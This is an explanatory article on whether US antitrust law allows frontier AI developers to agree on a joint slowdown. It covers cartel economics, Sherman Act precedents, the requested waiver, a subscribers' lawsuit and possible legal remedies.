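Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to compete less, and a joint slowdown would be such an agreement, whatever its purpose. In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for permission to coordinate a slowdown. Critics replied that he was asking to form a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell or how hard they compete. Members of a cartel all gain at their customers' expense, whereas a company that raises its rivals' costs gains at the rivals' expense.

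### How a slowdown could work like a cartel

Most cartels raise prices or restrict output. But companies also compete by improving their products, which is expensive. If they all agree to improve their products more slowly, each company saves money and none falls behind the others.

Suppose four AI developers each have 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month. Each developer releases a better model every January and July, which costs it $400 million each time. If they agree to skip the July release, together they save $1.6 billion, and they keep their subscribers because nobody else offers anything better. If the July models would have been worth an extra $10 a month to each subscriber, the 40 million subscribers lose $2.4 billion in value over the six months.

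Each developer would be tempted to cheat. A developer that broke the agreement and released a model in July would earn $120 by January from every subscriber it took from the other three. It would cover its costs if it won 3.3 million of their 30 million subscribers, or one in nine. Cartels therefore have to monitor their members. A sincere safety agreement would need the same monitoring, so an outsider could not easily tell it from a cartel.

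They differ in what the public gets. In the example, subscribers lose $800 million more than the companies save. The agreement would be worth having if skipping July also lowered the chance of a $100 billion accident by more than 0.8 percentage points.

Carmakers have twice been accused of slowing technology together. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American manufacturers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Pollution controls protect the public, whereas AI developers say they would hold back technology that endangers it. This moral difference is important, but American courts may give it little weight.

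### Who would gain and who would lose

The leading developer would keep its lead for longer. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own training delay and Amodei proposed a legal speed limit. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading. Investors may have thought slower progress would benefit Anthropic, but the shares had dropped below their initial price of $83 the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery.

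A slowdown would also benefit a company preparing to sell shares, because lower training costs would raise its profits while investors were studying its accounts. Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay Anthropic's share sale. OpenAI, however, postponed its sale until at least 2027, which is hard to explain if it wanted a slowdown to make its accounts look better.

Developers short of computing power could move chips from training to serving customers. If a company uses 40% of its chips for training and the rest to serve customers, halving the training share would let it serve a third more customers without buying more chips.

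An agreement to slow down would hurt subscribers, chipmakers and any member that had been about to overtake the leader. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, argued in March that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, and said it was a blessing to have at least five frontier developers whose models kept leapfrogging one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). His argument would be much weaker if those developers agreed on a common pace.

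Developers outside the agreement might gain more from it than its members. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones in December, so if a slowdown left out open-weight developers and lasted longer than that, the members could lose their customers. A profitable AI cartel would have to include those developers or keep their models off the market.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

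Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Whoever brings the case must first prove an agreement, so a company that slows down entirely by itself does not break section 1. The agreement need not be written, and courts can infer one from what companies said and did.

If there was an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason:

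1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition.
2. The companies show that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as per se illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause would be such an agreement, because rivals would promise one another to hold back new models. He quotes a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football, in which the Court grouped output limits with price-fixing. The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case, because teams cannot run a league without agreeing on some things. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since each can sell its models without any agreement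 with the others.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court said Congress had already chosen competition, so it did not have to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. It said an industry that thought it should be an exception should ask Congress to change the law.

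This is a serious problem for AI companies, because the main argument for pacing is that competition makes AI more dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider that successful plaintiffs can collect three times their damages, so the $2.4 billion loss in the example would become $7.2 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials decide not to.

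Companies may, however, lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned jointly for laws against trucks. But the protection covers only persuasion. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had agreed to stop representing poor defendants until the city raised their pay, because they had sought the change by jointly withholding their services. AI companies may therefore campaign together for a law slowing AI development, but they may not jointly stop training until Congress passes one.

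### Four ways to slow down

A public call for slower progress is the safest of the four, particularly if it is addressed to the government. The risk grows when a company tells its rivals that it will slow down if they do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has treated such offers as unlawful even when nobody accepted them. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of using a call with investors to offer its competitor a truce in a price war. Valassis settled without admitting it had broken the law.

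The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group, wrote in 2026 that the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. An unfriendly official could read that as an offer to those developers. But the statement is also an opinion on an important public question, which would make it much harder to punish than a remark about the price of newspaper inserts.

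Competition law also allows companies to slow down separately. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra need nobody's permission, as long as each company decided independently. A company may even copy a competitor. Amodei says this happens without any agreement, because companies become more interested in a safety practice when people who turned down their job offers tell them they chose Anthropic for it.

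When competitors all do something that would be against each one's interest if it acted alone, courts treat this as a sign of a secret agreement. If a company has said that slowing down alone would hurt it, a later slowdown at the same time as its rivals would look more suspicious. Lawyers would therefore look carefully at what the companies had said beforehand.

Courts would probably judge a shared safety standard under the rule of reason. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have tested only models already on sale because they feared legal trouble. The paper also lists common tests, reports of accidents and near misses, and shared computing power for safety research as useful forms of cooperation. None of these requires companies to agree on how fast they will improve their products.

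Whether a standard is lawful depends heavily on what it requires. Developers who agree that a model must pass certain tests before release can still race to pass them, but an agreement to wait 90 days between releases stops them competing on speed. A standard can also shut out a rival. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electric wires, sent 230 recruits to a meeting of a fire-safety association to vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court later refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust law, because the association was a private body. An AI standard would raise the same concern if closed-model companies wrote it and open-weight models could not meet it.

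An agreement to limit the speed of AI development carries the most legal risk. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a court may rule a contract between them illegal per se.

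In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. He adds that commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold but are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

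### The request for a waiver

Amodei's second step toward pacing is coordination among companies in democratic countries, which depends partly on whether competition law allows it. He wrote in September that the government should mediate talks between AI developers "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would not necessarily let companies agree to the limits on the rate of progress that his essay also proposes.

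Anthropic had wanted clearer law well before then, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes its advice that regulators should issue guidance on safety cooperation within the industry. Earlier in 2026, before the essay, senators had also secured a narrow exemption from competition law for AI companies in a version of the yearly defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

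Altman said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin. His position is compatible with Amodei's if OpenAI meant its own precautions and shared tests, which are mostly legal already. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

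FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University on 15 September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought such companies wanted barriers to entry that would protect their position. He did not name Anthropic, and he said that this was his personal opinion and that the president set AI policy.

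Ferguson is right that the two requests would be more worrying together. High profits normally attract new competitors, which makes a cartel hard to sustain, but a barrier to entry keeps them out. His argument is weaker against Anthropic's actual proposals, since most of the rules Anthropic supports exempt small developers. The argument is stronger against mandatory tests for open-weight models, because those models are the most likely to take customers from companies that had slowed down.

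Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", business slang for building protection from competition. According to Law360, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay, and much of the disagreement may be about which of the two the companies want.

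David Sacks has advised frightened companies to slow down without asking permission. That advice is legally correct if each company acts alone, but it does not help companies that want to agree with each other on a pace.

Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that his staff discussed cooperation between AI companies every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. He wanted a strong American AI industry but did not want companies to break the law by sharing information. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were by then reportedly working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. Assefi would not say what he thought of that arrangement. Its existence suggests that fear of antitrust law does not prevent all cooperation.

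An American exemption would not apply in the European Union, which has its own law against cartels. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In the same report, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

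### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California over an alleged deal to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

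The plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal deal largely in public, on the day the essay appeared. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, responded favourably to the essay within hours. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, much as in the example of the skipped July release.

The law protects lobbying, and the plaintiffs do not object to the companies lobbying for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

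The plaintiffs' difficulty is proving an agreement. Altman and Musk could share Amodei's concerns, and even praise his plan, without promising to carry it out. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required complaints of this kind to include facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough.

The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably a 1939 case in which a Texas cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking each to insist on higher ticket prices at competing cinemas. Each distributor could see from the letter that the other seven had received it. They largely did as he asked, and the Supreme Court found they had conspired, although nobody proved they had discussed it with one another. Amodei's essay was also an invitation to competitors, each of whom could see that the others had received it.

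The companies' next actions fit the 1939 case less well. OpenAI had its own safety reasons for delaying training and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released a successor in November. The plaintiffs would also have to show that their subscriptions were worth less than they would otherwise have been, and little can have changed in the six days before they sued.

No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. Even if the case fails, it could discourage cooperation, because lawyers will now expect any public statement supporting pacing to appear in a complaint.

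### Karpf's objection and the problem of going first

Karpf doubts that the companies can be trusted to supervise one another, even if the law lets them. Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who can do their job because the government puts them in the bank and can impose large fines. An evaluator whom a company invites in has no such power. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its accounts.

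Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. For an evaluator with the same skills earning $80,000, a fifth as much, the obvious next step would be to apply to Anthropic. If the evaluator earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from people with a large stake in the company. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges's criticism of METR, the evaluation group Amodei gave as an example. Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

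Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Since his first essay, Amodei has wanted governments to pass laws requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Until such a law exists, however, Karpf's objection applies to the evaluators now working at Anthropic.

The usual defence of coordination is that no company can slow down alone. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter that asked developers to pause for six months, and none did. Felstead reports METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete by itself doubles about every four months. If a company waits while its competitors keep to that trend, the gap grows quickly:

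| Length of the wait | How much longer the tasks are that competitors' models can complete |
|---|---|
| 14 days | about 8% |
| 6 weeks | about 27% |
| 75 days | about 53% |
| 1 year | 8 times as long |

These figures assume that each day of waiting delays a company's progress by a day. They help explain why Anthropic accepted a 14-day wait for itself but wants a law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. A leading company can stay ahead despite short delays, particularly if customers value its caution, but a long one could let a less careful developer overtake it. In that case, the delay would not have made anyone safer.

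That is a good reason for all frontier developers to slow down together, but it does not mean they should choose the pace themselves, because a government could set it for them.

### Ways to make a slowdown legal

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They instead propose a structure for safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington. Under existing law, companies could discuss test methods and accidents fairly safely, especially if lawyers attended and the companies published what they had discussed, but they could not safely promise to train more slowly.

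Clearer guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department would help with such talks. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidelines even though he is wary of an exemption. The agencies took public comments from 23 February to 24 April 2026 on whether to issue more guidance, according to Abbott's *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026). Felstead reports that several comments asked for protection for AI safety work.

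Companies could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop customers or states from suing.

Felstead suggests two narrow statutes. One would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. The Act does not cover agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. He would make the process transparent, temporary and open to review. The other statute would copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. It would protect warnings about dangerous models but not agreements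 on how fast to develop them.

The president may already have some power to protect companies that agree to slow down. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to restrict supply would be unusual, and a court might find that the Act does not allow it.

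| Remedy | Could it cover an agreed speed limit? | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Talks under existing law | No | Federal agencies, states and customers |
| New agency guidelines | Perhaps, but only as a statement of how the agencies would judge one | States and customers |
| Business review letter | Yes, if the department accepts the plan | States and customers |
| Amended research law | Yes, for pauses that meet its conditions | Anyone, but under the rule of reason and possibly for actual losses only |
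| Narrow exemption | Only if Congress includes speed limits | Nobody, if the companies keep to its terms and it also overrides state antitrust law |
| Limit set by government | No agreement needed | Nobody, for obeying the limit |

A legal limit is the simplest solution, as Felstead says, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. It also partly answers Karpf's objection, since the government could punish companies that broke it. Amodei's proposals moved toward a legal limit between September and November, and the waiting period in his second essay would not require any agreement between companies. Companies could still lobby for a limit that suited them, so the usual safeguards against regulatory capture would matter as much as before.

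Passing an exemption before a full safety law would be quicker but riskier. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a public official to approve each pause, letting new developers join on equal terms, and making the exemption expire after a few months. It could also forbid the companies to discuss prices, customers or wages, since they do not need to discuss these in order to slow down.
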